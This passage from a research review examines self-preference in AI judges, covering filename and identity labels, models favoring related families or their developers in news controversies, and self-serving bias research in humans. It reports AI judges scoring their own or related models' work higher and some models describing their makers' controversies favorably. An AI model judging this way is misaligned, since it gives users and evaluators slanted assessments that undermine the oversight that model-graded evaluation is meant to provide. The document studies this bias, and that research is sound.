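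Reputation seems to explain some of the results in a later study. As Chae and colleagues describe it, Saraf and colleagues (2025) showed blog posts to three commercial judges with no label, a true label or one of two false labels. The label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them. This made Claude seem to favor itself and Gemini seem to disfavor itself, but the same result would appear if both judges thought more highly of the name "Claude". Chae and colleagues also cite two studies that varied the type of author. Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) found that judges ranked experts highest, followed by people in general, language models and unknown authors. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that judges paid more attention to the label than to the content.

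Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested whether putting a real model's name in a filename changes the scores given by three recent judges: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Popov wrote four documents without AI help and had each judge rate their writing from 0 to 10 under different filenames, such as "Document_from_Claude.md". Each judge rated each version 152 times. Compared with rival models' names, the judge's own name changed the score by −0.04 points for GPT, −0.10 for Claude and +0.05 for Gemini.

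The effects on single documents were much larger than the averages. Claude's own name lowered the score of a book excerpt by 0.56 points and an overview of junior chess by 0.49, but raised the score of an answer to an economics exam question by 0.75. The effect on the exam answer also depended on how Popov delivered the text to Claude. The "Claude" filename raised the score by 0.69 when the text came through the usual service, had no effect when another Claude model passed the text along, and lowered the score by 0.28 when Claude opened an uploaded file. Popov tried this with only one document, but the result suggests that a label effect measured in one setup may not hold in another.

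Popov then repeated the test with 90 texts written by models from the same three companies. When judging texts from their own company's model, GPT gave scores 0.02 points higher under the correct name than under a rival's name, and Gemini gave scores 0.16 points higher. Claude's increase of 0.02 was within the margin of error. All three judges scored texts labeled with a model's name 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than texts labeled with a person's name. A penalty of this size might explain some of the 0.43-point gap that Chae and colleagues found, but probably not most of it.

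In Popov's study, when the filename didn't name an author, GPT scored texts from its own company's model 0.34 points higher than expected from how high the judge's scores usually are and the writer's general quality. Gemini scored its own company's model 0.55 points higher than expected, and Claude scored its own 0.28 points lower. Chae and colleagues corrected for the same two factors and found almost no self-preference on average. The studies used different judges and tasks, but one likely reason for the different results is that Popov's judges scored prose, which carries a model's style, while Chae's judged selections of ready-made sentences.

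The effect of Popov's labels may also be small because a model name marks text as the judge's own only if the judge can identify itself by that name. The phrase "your own selection" does not require this.

### Reviewing one's own earlier turn

In a conversation, a model's earlier answers appear where its replies normally do, so no one needs to tell it who wrote them. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models in this situation resist corrections to their work. Four mid-level models wrote answers to prompts with simple requirements, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. A program identified answers that broke a requirement and confirmed that a small edit would fix the problem without causing another. The model that wrote the answer then accepted or rejected the edit in the same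 conversation, and a model from another family judged the same edit in a new conversation.

Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to 2.7). If the writers were defending their own work, the difference should be positive, so these results make a large effect of that kind unlikely. A smaller pilot, covering only 11 drafts, used a label instead of the real conversation. Two models accepted 44.3% of good edits to "a draft you wrote" and 43.5% when the prompt attributed the draft to another AI model.

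The main comparison also doesn't separate the effect of authorship from differences in strictness. The four writers rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of the edits, while the models they were compared with rejected between 8.8% and 43.6%. Showing the draft to a fresh copy of the writer would have held strictness constant. The task also requires little subjective judgment, since it is clear whether a text is in capital letters. A label can have more influence on a judgment of originality, because there is no definite answer.

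### Telling a model which model it is

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, manipulated the model's identity. They ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries on eight models, mostly using a word-pairing task adapted from research on human attitudes. The model receives a list of 16 words, half good (such as "love" and "success") and half bad (such as "war" and "failure"), and writes one of two names after each word. It scores 100% if it gives the good words to its own name and the bad words to its rival's, and 50% if it splits them evenly.

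On their companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 87% and 98%. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o through its application programming interface (API), which other software uses to reach the model, the preference disappeared. GPT-4o scored 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini.

The explanation was the system prompt, the instructions that the developer places before the conversation. On the website, the prompt began with a statement that the model was ChatGPT. Through the API there was no such statement, and GPT-4o didn't reliably identify itself. When the researchers asked GPT-4o which version of Claude it was, it usually answered that it was based on Claude 2.0.

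Lehr and colleagues then used the system prompt to assign each model an identity, either its own or its rival's. The scores below show how strongly each model favored its real name:

| Model and rival | With its true identity | With the rival's identity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, against Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | 90% | 12% |
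| Llama 3.3 70B, against Qwen | 64% | 6% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B, against Llama | 99% | 32% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, against Mistral | 96% | 61% |
| Mistral Large 3, against DeepSeek | 91% | 39% |

The false identity reversed the preference in six of the eight rows and weakened it in the other two. The preference also reversed with "Kingo", a model the researchers invented. When the system prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it scored 92% in favor of GPT over Kingo, and when the prompt identified it as Kingo, it scored 0.1%. GPT-4o could not have learned to favor Kingo in training, so its preference for Kingo must have come from the prompt.

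The finding that the preference disappears without an identity comes from GPT-4o alone. Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored between 77% and 87% in favor of its own name when the system prompt said it was not Gemini, so its preference for the name seems to have other causes too. The manipulation may also work less well on newer models. When Lehr and colleagues asked four reasoning models about their identity through APIs, the models named the correct model family in nearly every trial, even when the question assumed the wrong one.

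The preference extended to the models' makers. GPT-4o's score for OpenAI over Google was 98% when it was given its true identity and 10% when it was given Gemini's. Identity had a weaker effect on preferences between the companies' chief executives. GPT-4o's score for OpenAI's Sam Altman over Google's Sundar Pichai fell from 38% to 9%, but Gemini's score for Pichai over Altman was about 95% whichever identity it was given.

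### Ratings of job candidates and products

Pairing "love" with a name has no consequences, so Lehr and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice on realistic decisions. They told each model either its true identity or its rival's. The models then rated, from 1 to 7, a job candidate who praised one AI model and dismissed the other, or a security program or hospital chatbot built on one of the two.

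Most of the differences were small. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave 5.17 to the candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. Because the models' ratings varied little from one query to the next, even small differences could often decide which option was rated higher. Lehr and colleagues calculated from separate ratings that a randomly chosen rating of the option matching the assigned identity would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other option 65.6% of the time. The models never had to choose between the two options.

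The 65.6% figure also combines two quite different results. Averaging the paper's detailed figures gives 59.5% when the models were told their true identity and 71.7% when they were told a false one. Gemini averaged 50.2%, or no overall preference, when told its true identity, though it did favor a rival when given that rival's name. A deployed model would normally be told its true identity, so 65.6% probably overstates how often this bias would affect a decision in ordinary use.

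In these experiments, the models rated people and products, not their own writing. Researchers could combine the two approaches by assigning a judge an identity and showing it texts labeled with the names of real models. If the judge were responding to reputation, the label "Gemini" would have the same effect whatever the judge's assigned identity. If it were favoring texts labeled as its own, the label would raise scores most when its assigned identity was Gemini.

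### Priming and role-play

Lehr and colleagues considered two other explanations for the effect of assigned identity. The first is priming, in which mentioning a name makes the model view it more favorably. They tested this with system prompts such as "You are not ChatGPT", which contain the name but deny the identity. If mentioning the name were enough, these prompts should also have raised the preference for GPT.

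Prompts that told the model who it wasn't had a much weaker effect than the original prompts, and often the opposite one. Lehr and colleagues ran six comparisons between a prompt denying the model's true identity and one denying its rival's. In four, the model favored its own name less when the prompt denied its true identity, and three of these differences were statistically significant. In the other two, it favored its own name more. The researchers conclude that priming may play some part but can't explain the main result, which seems right given how large the original effects were.

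The second explanation is role-play. A model may treat a system prompt that begins "You are ChatGPT" as an instruction to write as ChatGPT would, and a company's product might well speak highly of itself. Under this explanation, the model produces what the character would say and has no lasting preference of its own. Assigned characters can affect how a model answers questions about itself. In G.'s experiments with personas, Llama attributed different summaries to itself depending on whether it was playing a pirate or a dragon.

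To test this, Lehr and colleagues added an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". They reasoned that a model playing a role would switch to the role of an unbiased model, while a deeper bias would persist. Gemini's word-pairing scores hardly changed, but GPT-4o's score for its own name over Gemini's fell from 94% to 84%. In the ratings of candidates and products, they repeated only the six comparisons with Claude. The option matching the assigned identity won 64.9% of the time, compared with 66.1% in the same six without the instruction.

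For this to count against role-play, role-play would have to predict a different result, and it isn't clear that it does. The instruction left the assigned identity in place, so the model could have been playing a ChatGPT that tries to be neutral and doesn't quite manage it. A real preference might also persist or fade under such an instruction, depending on how well the model can control it. In terms of probability,

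odds after the test = odds before × P(bias persists | real preference) / P(bias persists | role-play).

Suppose the bias would persist after an instruction to be neutral with a probability of 0.9 if the preference is real and 0.8 if it is role-play. Seeing it persist would then raise the probability that the preference is real from 50% to only 53%. The test would be informative only if the instruction usually stopped role-play, and the researchers did not measure how often it does.

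Researchers could test whether the instruction detects role-play by giving a model an openly fictional role, such as a salesperson for an invented brand of shoes, and adding the same instruction. If the model still favored the brand, the instruction would be a poor way to detect role-play. If it became neutral about the shoes but still favored its assigned identity, Lehr and colleagues' argument would be much stronger.

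The word-pairing task also makes neutrality difficult. The model is instructed to choose a name for every word and not to answer randomly, so it can be neutral only by deliberately splitting its choices evenly or by refusing. GPT-4o refused 65 times with the instruction to be "neutral and unbiased" and 91 times with a milder version. The scores exclude refusals, so they miss some of the instruction's effect.

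Another experiment avoids this problem by assigning the models no identity. Lehr and colleagues replaced the models' names with two groups of pronouns, such as "me" and "myself" in the first and "they" and "other" in the second, and used no system prompt. GPT-4o matched the first group with good words and the second with bad words 98% to almost 100% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so about 80% of the time. The researchers infer that the models already associate "me" with "good", and that assigning an identity extends this association to a name.

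This is better evidence against the idea that the models were only obeying a request to play ChatGPT. It doesn't rule out role-play in a broader sense, because developers train chat models to speak as a helpful assistant even when there is no system prompt. The association could also come from human writing, which makes up most of the text that models learn from. If people tend to use "me" with kinder words than "they", a model could learn the pairing without applying it to itself. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the pattern may begin with associations in the training text. Running the pronoun task on a base model, which has had no assistant training, could help test this. If the base model paired the words in the same way, the association would probably have come from human writing.

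## Favoring related models and their makers

Some leaderboards leave the judge out of the ranking so that it can't favor itself, but they may still rank its relatives. A judge shows same-family preference if it favors the outputs of models that share a developer, a base model or training data with it. Unrelated models can also resemble each other by making the same mistakes. These relations often overlap, but each predicts a different pattern:

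| Relation to the judge | What a judge should favor if this relation matters |
|---|---|
| Same developer | All of the developer's models, even those that write differently, if the judge knows or can guess who made them |
| Same base model | Models built on that base, including those from other companies |
| Trained on the judge's outputs | Models in proportion to how much of their training text came from the judge |
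| Similar right and wrong answers | Any model that shares its mistakes, whoever made it |

### Judging models trained on the judge's own text

Developers often train one model (the student) on text written by a stronger model (the teacher). If the teacher or a related model later judges the student, it may reward traits that the student copied from the teacher. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each teacher's answers, then did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. All the students started as base models, so they had not already learned another assistant's habits. The teachers then compared the students' answers on two benchmarks.

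The preference leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with the average of its win rates under both teachers. Suppose student A wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when B's teacher does. The average is 50%, and its own teacher's figure is 20% higher than that. If there are no ties, student B's figures are the same, so the score is 20%. In general, if D is the gap between the two teachers' verdicts and a is a student's average win rate,

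score = D / (4a(1 − a)).

The same 20-point gap would give a score of 31% if one student won 80% of the time on average, so the scores aren't simply differences in win rates.

| Teachers being compared | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If every teacher favored its own students just because it had taught them, the last row should also be clearly positive. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar writing styles or prefer the same kind of answer. The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it can't show which one is biased. The table would look much the same if only Gemini had unusual preferences.

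Li and colleagues then varied the relation between judge and teacher, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. When they trained new students on the first students' outputs, the score was still 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts. The score fell to 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the teachers as judges, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Sharing a developer therefore seems to matter little by itself, though weaker judges also give noisier verdicts, which would hide some favoritism.

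The score rose with the share of the students' training text that came from the teacher, and the researchers found no safe threshold. It was only 5.2% when the students learned from the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers instead of copying its text, and −2.7% when they just saw four of the teacher's answers in the prompt.

The judges could not reliably identify their students' text. Their accuracy ranged from 29.8% to 53.2%, while a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. The students' text therefore contains traces of the teacher, even if the judge can't identify their source. Having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style lowered the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes lowered it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%, so other features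 probably matter too.

### Separating family preference from quality

A judge may rate its relatives highly because they write well. To allow for this, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers to 596 prompts from nine GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral models. Three people rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and correctness, and the nine models rated them too. The researchers then fitted a model that, in simplified form, is

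judge's rating = judge's leniency + β · human rating + γ · own + λ · family.

"Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 if another model in its family did. Each is 0 otherwise. Suppose β is 0.8, λ is 0.02 and two answers both have a human rating of 0.9. Leaving leniency aside, the judge would give 0.72 to an answer from an unrelated model and 0.74 to one from another model in its family.

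GPT and Claude judges favored models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet higher scores than expected. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The effects were small, but most models' average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and a bias of about 0.02 was as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

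The human raters' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.28. If their ratings miss part of an answer's quality, the formula can count a judge's accurate scores for a good model family as bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human ratings with those of a model family left out of the analysis, so rater noise is less likely to be the whole explanation.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied four families of open models, and no model judged its own text. Each family's judge compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. An obvious measure of bias, the difference between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others, almost exactly followed the quality of the families' answers, with a correlation of 0.95. By that measure, Qwen looked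 heavily biased (16.0 points) and Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, looked fair (−0.4).

The better comparison keeps the writer fixed and changes the judge:

| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
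| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The last column comes from unrounded figures.) All four families got more support from their own judge, by 6.7 points on average. Adjusting for human verdicts on a subset of the answers did not weaken the effect. The average falls to 3.7 points without Qwen's judge.

Familiarity may explain much of this preference. Answers from a judge's own family were more predictable to the judge, with a typical perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the preference, because some other feature could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to the judge.

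### Judges that look at images

Models that handle images as well as text show similar patterns. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), 12 models each captioned 4,500 images and then scored all the captions, both with and without human captions for comparison. After adjusting the 1.296 million scores for how strict each judge was and how good each model's captions were, the researchers found that all 12 models had rated their own captions higher than the average judge did.

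Four models built on Alibaba's Qwen language models also tended to favor one another. Nine of their 12 judgments of one another were above average, the second-highest count among all 495 possible groups of four models. The group includes Molmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, so the preference extends beyond one company's models, as expected if it comes from their shared base. LLaVA-1.5 favored two later LLaVA models whose developers had reused parts of it or its training data. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favored each other, although different companies made them. Koyama and colleagues could not determine why, because the companies don't disclose enough about how they trained the models.

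The adjusted scores show the direction of a preference better than its size. They depend on how much the judges disagree about a model, so one unusual judge can change them a lot. Qwen2.5-VL's score for itself rose from 0.49 to 0.93 when the researchers removed LLaVA-1.5.

Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found much less favoritism when comparing how models trained to have different characters judged the same stories. The judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favored stories from their own character or model family. Being from the same family as the model that wrote a story also didn't help a judge recognize that model's character. Two judges can therefore disagree about a story because they have different standards, without either favoring related models.

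### Sharing the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured relatedness by what models get right and wrong. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 60% of a set of ten-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 36% of the questions (0.6 × 0.6) and choose the same wrong option on about 2% (0.4 × 0.4 / 9), so they would agree on about 38%. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.52. The researchers used the models' probabilities for each option, not just their top choices.

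Researchers collected answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar the models were. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the judges, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). The correlation between a judge's marks for the models and their similarity to that judge averaged 0.84. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

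A judge can produce this result without favoring any model. Suppose it marks 100 answers by comparing them with its own, 40 of which are wrong. A model that gives the same 60 right answers and the same 40 wrong ones gets 100 marks. Another model also has 60 right answers, but its 40 mistakes are on questions the judge got right. It agrees with the judge on only 20 questions, so it gets 20 marks. The two models are equally accurate, and the judge would give each set of answers the same mark whichever model had written it.

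Goel and colleagues compare their result to affinity bias in people, such as interviewers' preference for candidates who know the same things they do. An interviewer can have this bias without thinking about group membership, because a candidate's answer may simply sound right.

### Resemblance or affiliation

If judges favor related models because of shared style, data or mistakes, that counts against explaining self-preference purely by the text being the judge's own. A student model's answer can benefit from the same traits even though the teacher didn't write it, and the judge's own text may be favored most only because it has the most of those traits. Judges might instead be confusing their relatives' text with their own. But Li and colleagues' judges were poor at identifying their students' text, so this confusion would have to affect a judge's scores without showing up when it is asked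 who wrote the text. A judge could also have a separate preference for its own text in addition to the family effect, and *Play Favorites* found both in GPT and Claude models.

Favor based on a known affiliation would be more like people's favoritism toward their own group. It would require the judge to believe that the writer belongs to its family. Changing only the label on an answer should then change how much the judge favors it. None of the family effects above show this, because the judges weren't told who had written the answers. Popov's filenames did name the models, but they had little effect on average.

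### Controversies about a model's own developer

When a model discusses news about a company, it is usually clear whether that company made the model. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models describe their own developers' controversies more favorably than those of competitors. They registered their plan in advance, then had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories using 25 prompt templates. Most of the stories came from *The New York Times* or links on the technology site Hacker News. The researchers scored how favorable each response was and estimated how much higher models scored when discussing their own company than when discussing others. A model that treated every company equally favorably would not count as biased.

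They found strong evidence of such favoritism (p < 0.00001) in models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, but none in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The estimate for xAI was 0.15, on a scale where 1 would mean that a model was always entirely favorable to its own company and entirely unfavorable to the others. In one of the most extreme responses, Grok 4.3 read a blog post about Grok consulting Elon Musk's posts before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. When asked how the user should act toward xAI as a result, it answered that no changes were needed.

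Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro helped select the stories by rating how damaging they were. If it was lenient toward Google, it may have picked the wrong Google stories, though models from all seven companies discussed the same selection.

This is closer to in-group favoritism than anything in the family studies, but affiliation may not be the cause. The models may have seen more of their developer's own account of events in training, and would then repeat it whether or not they knew who had made them. Finke and Casper also consider that companies may have trained the behavior deliberately or by accident, or that it may be a form of misalignment that no one intended. Affiliation can matter, since Lehr and colleagues reversed GPT-4o's preference for OpenAI over Google by telling it that it was Gemini. If a false identity also changed how a model described these controversies, affiliation would be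 the better explanation. Models from three of the seven companies showed no detectable favoritism, which suggests that it depends on how a company trains its models and is not common to all language models.

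## Self-serving bias in people and the dispute over its cause

Self-serving bias is people's tendency to judge evidence, credit or fairness in their own favor. Psychologists often use the term more narrowly, for how people explain their successes and failures. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) defines it as taking responsibility for desirable outcomes and blaming outside causes for undesirable ones. For example, drivers may blame an accident on the weather but credit a near miss to their own quick reactions.

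In this narrow form the bias is large. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) combined 266 studies in *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* and found an average effect of 0.96 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.02). If people's ratings follow a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen success gets a more self-crediting explanation than a randomly chosen failure about 75% of the time.

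Self-serving bias also varies with culture. Heine and Hamamura (2007) combined studies that measured self-enhancement in 30 ways and found an effect of 0.87 among Westerners, 0.52 among Asian Americans and −0.01 among East Asians. Mezulis and colleagues, who looked only at explanations of success and failure, found that the bias was weaker in Eastern cultures but not completely absent.

The bias also affects judgments of fairness. Messick and Sentis (1979) described one person who had worked 7 hours and received $25, and another who had worked 10 hours. Participants who imagined having worked the 10 hours thought $35.24 was fair pay for themselves, while those who imagined having worked only 7 thought the other person should get $30.29. Equal hourly pay would give the second person $35.71 and equal total pay would give $25, so both groups could defend their answers, but each leaned toward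 the principle that favored it.

People also overrate their own abilities and contributions. *The Better-than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* combined data from more than 950,000 people, found that they tend to rate themselves above the average person, and estimated the effect size at 0.78. Ross and Sicoly (1979) found that married people overestimate their own share of the housework, which *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites as a source of disagreement. They may do this because they see all of their own work but only some of their partner's, rather than out of vanity. Owners often ask more for an object than they would have paid for it, but they may just dislike losing it.

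### The same lawsuit from two sides

It is hard to tell whether someone who takes credit for a success deserves it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people opposing interests. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of such experiments that the two ran with colleagues. Participants played the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same 27 pages of material from a real case. Before negotiating, they privately guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy, and said what settlement they considered fair.

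Plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $14,500 higher than defendants', and the settlements they considered fair averaged about $17,700 higher. Because roles were assigned at random, earlier experience or opinions can't easily explain these differences.

The researchers also varied when participants learned their roles. Pairs who learned their roles before reading the case failed to settle 28% of the time, compared with 6% for pairs who learned them afterward. Both groups had the same reasons to bargain hard, so the difference probably came from how they read the evidence. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias results from evaluating information selectively. In another experiment, having participants list the weaknesses of their own case reduced the failure rate from 35% to 4%.

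Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had earlier found that strikes in a bargaining game lasted longer when the two sides disagreed more about what was fair. That correlation could arise because stubborn negotiators both claim more and hold out longer, so the experiment on the timing of roles is better evidence that the bias itself prevents agreement.

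### Bias without lying

A person who claims that a favorable price is fair may be lying, or may believe it because of a self-serving bias. One way to tell these apart is to ask for a private answer and pay for accuracy. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, did this with 112 people in groups of four. Two played the buyer and seller of a company, and the other two advised them as agents. After advising their clients, the agents told only the experimenter what they thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if their private estimates were within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate of $14 million.

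The sellers' agents' private estimates averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' agents' averaged $9.8 million. Some agents received a flat fee, some shared in their client's result, and others could hope for future business, but these differences had no significant effect on the estimates. When the researchers repeated the experiment and paid every agent a flat fee, the averages were $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Letting agents get to know their clients made no significant difference either.

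The agents knew that their roles had influenced them, but they underestimated how much. In the first experiment, the sellers' agents thought they had gone $0.89 million too high, and the buyers' agents thought they had gone $0.13 million too low. These amounts add up to about $1.0 million of the $7.8 million gap. In the repeat, 57% of agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were right.

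This is good evidence of honest error, but the agents may not have been serving themselves. Those on a flat fee gained nothing from a biased private estimate. They had just advised one side, so they may have wanted to stay consistent, or the arguments for that side may have come to mind more easily. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman discuss both possibilities and say it is hard to call the flat-fee agents' bias self-serving.

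They also tested 139 professional auditors, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. The auditors read five accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

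The auditors had reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form mentioned "auditor independence and bias". But the cases were hypothetical and no client was paying them, so the experiment can't show how large the effect is in practice.

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals gradually come to slant their conclusions without noticing. An auditor who depends on a client for fees, for instance, may accept one debatable figure after another while sincerely believing that each decision is justified. According to the theory, some professionals may be corrupt, but most are unaware of how much the pressures have affected them, so their sincerity is poor evidence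 that they are independent.

*Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) describes a blind spot that leads people to think others are more prone to bias than they are themselves.

### Expectations or wishes

The oldest dispute about self-serving bias is whether it comes from a wish to look or feel good at all. In a 1975 review, *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality*, Miller and Ross argued that much of the evidence could be explained without such a wish. They found some evidence that people take too much credit for success, but very little that people protect themselves by explaining away failure. They reasoned that people usually expect to succeed and try to, so they naturally attribute success to their own effort and look for something unexpected that went wrong when they fail.

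An invented example shows how far expectations can go. Suppose a student who is good at a subject fails 5% of fair exams and 60% of unfair ones, while a weak student fails 70% and 90%. One exam in five is unfair. If a student is 90% sure that she is good at the subject and then fails, the probability that the exam was unfair is

(0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9) / 0.218 = 0.58,

where 0.218 is her overall probability of failing. She should also still be 66% sure that she is good at the subject. An observer who began with no idea whether she was good or weak, and so put the chance at 50%, should now think there is only a 33% chance that the exam was unfair. If she passes instead, she should become 97% sure of her ability. She credits herself for success and mostly blames the exam for failure, simply by applying the rules of probability to a confident starting belief.

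Experiments support part of this account. Shepperd and colleagues report that several early studies found more self-serving bias in men than in women, but these studies tended to use tasks at which men expected to do well. When researchers chose tasks at which women expected to do well and men poorly, women showed more of the bias. People who generally expect to do badly, such as those with depression, also tend to show less of it.

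Defenders of the motivational account replied that the bias grows when more is at stake for a person's self-image. In a 1976 experiment by Miller, one of the two critics, participants explained their test results in a more self-serving way when they believed the test was well established than when they believed it was new and unproven. Campbell and Sedikides (1999), in *Self-Threat Magnifies the Self-Serving Bias*, combined many such experiments and found that threats to the self increase the bias. Motivation can also shape a starting belief. The student may be 90% sure of her ability partly because she wants to be good at the subject.

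People may give some self-serving explanations to impress others. But in one experiment that Shepperd and colleagues describe, participants claimed more credit for a group's success when they thought their claims would stay private than when they thought the group would see them. The wish to make a good impression made participants more modest, so it couldn't have caused the private claims.

Tetlock and Levi (1982) doubted that experiments of this kind could settle the dispute, because each side could explain the other's results. Describing a test as more important, for example, might threaten people's self-image, but it might also make them think harder about their past results, which they remember as mostly good. Unless a theory specifies what people expect, remember and want in a given experiment, it can fit almost any outcome. Tetlock still holds this view, writing with Mitchell in *Psychological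 Elitism* (2025) that every cognitive explanation of judgment has a motive-based rival.

They also argue that psychologists shouldn't assume they know the real reasons for people's opinions better than those people do. This is a fair challenge to the theory of moral seduction, which Tetlock helped to develop, because an individual auditor's sincere opinion could be correct. Experiments that assign roles avoid this problem by comparing groups. If two groups read the same documents and reach different average estimates, the role affected at least one group, whatever its members say about their reasons.

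### How a wish can affect reasoning

Later researchers paid more attention to how people reach conclusions. Anderson and Slusher (1986) took up Tetlock and Levi's suggestion and proposed a two-stage model in which a motive influences which background knowledge people use, and people then choose an explanation from that knowledge. In this model, motivation and ordinary reasoning are parts of the same process rather than competing explanations.

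Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memory for supporting facts, often find some, and don't notice that a different wish would have led them to different facts. A student who wants to believe she will do well may remember her good grades and feel she has been objective. But if she can't remember any, she will have to accept the less pleasant conclusion.

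Kunda's account explains why the bias can be sincere and limited by evidence. It also fits the results on timing. In several experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to have to justify their judgments were less prone to certain errors, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. In the lawsuit experiments, what participants knew before they read the case also had a large effect.

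According to Shepperd and colleagues, motives also lead people to demand more evidence for conclusions they dislike than for ones they like. Surprise can also explain these unequal standards, though Shepperd and colleagues see no explanation except motivation. If bad news is also unexpected, it is reasonable to want more evidence for it, as the exam example shows.

Expectations and wishes are hard to separate because people usually expect what they want. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes one attempt. Celniker and Ditto (2024) asked people whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. The participants then rated the methods of an invented study of the policy, some of them without knowing its results. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to biased ratings. The separation isn't perfect, since people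 may believe a policy works partly because they support it, or the other way around.

The lawsuit experiments assigned roles at random, so the two sides' earlier beliefs were about the same on average. Prior expectations therefore can't easily explain why plaintiffs and defendants disagree. But a role also directs attention, and someone asked to play the plaintiff may look for facts that help the plaintiff because that is the job, without much caring who wins. The evidence now favors a mixture of motives and ordinary reasoning, but the share of each is uncertain and probably differs from case to case.

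### People judging their own work

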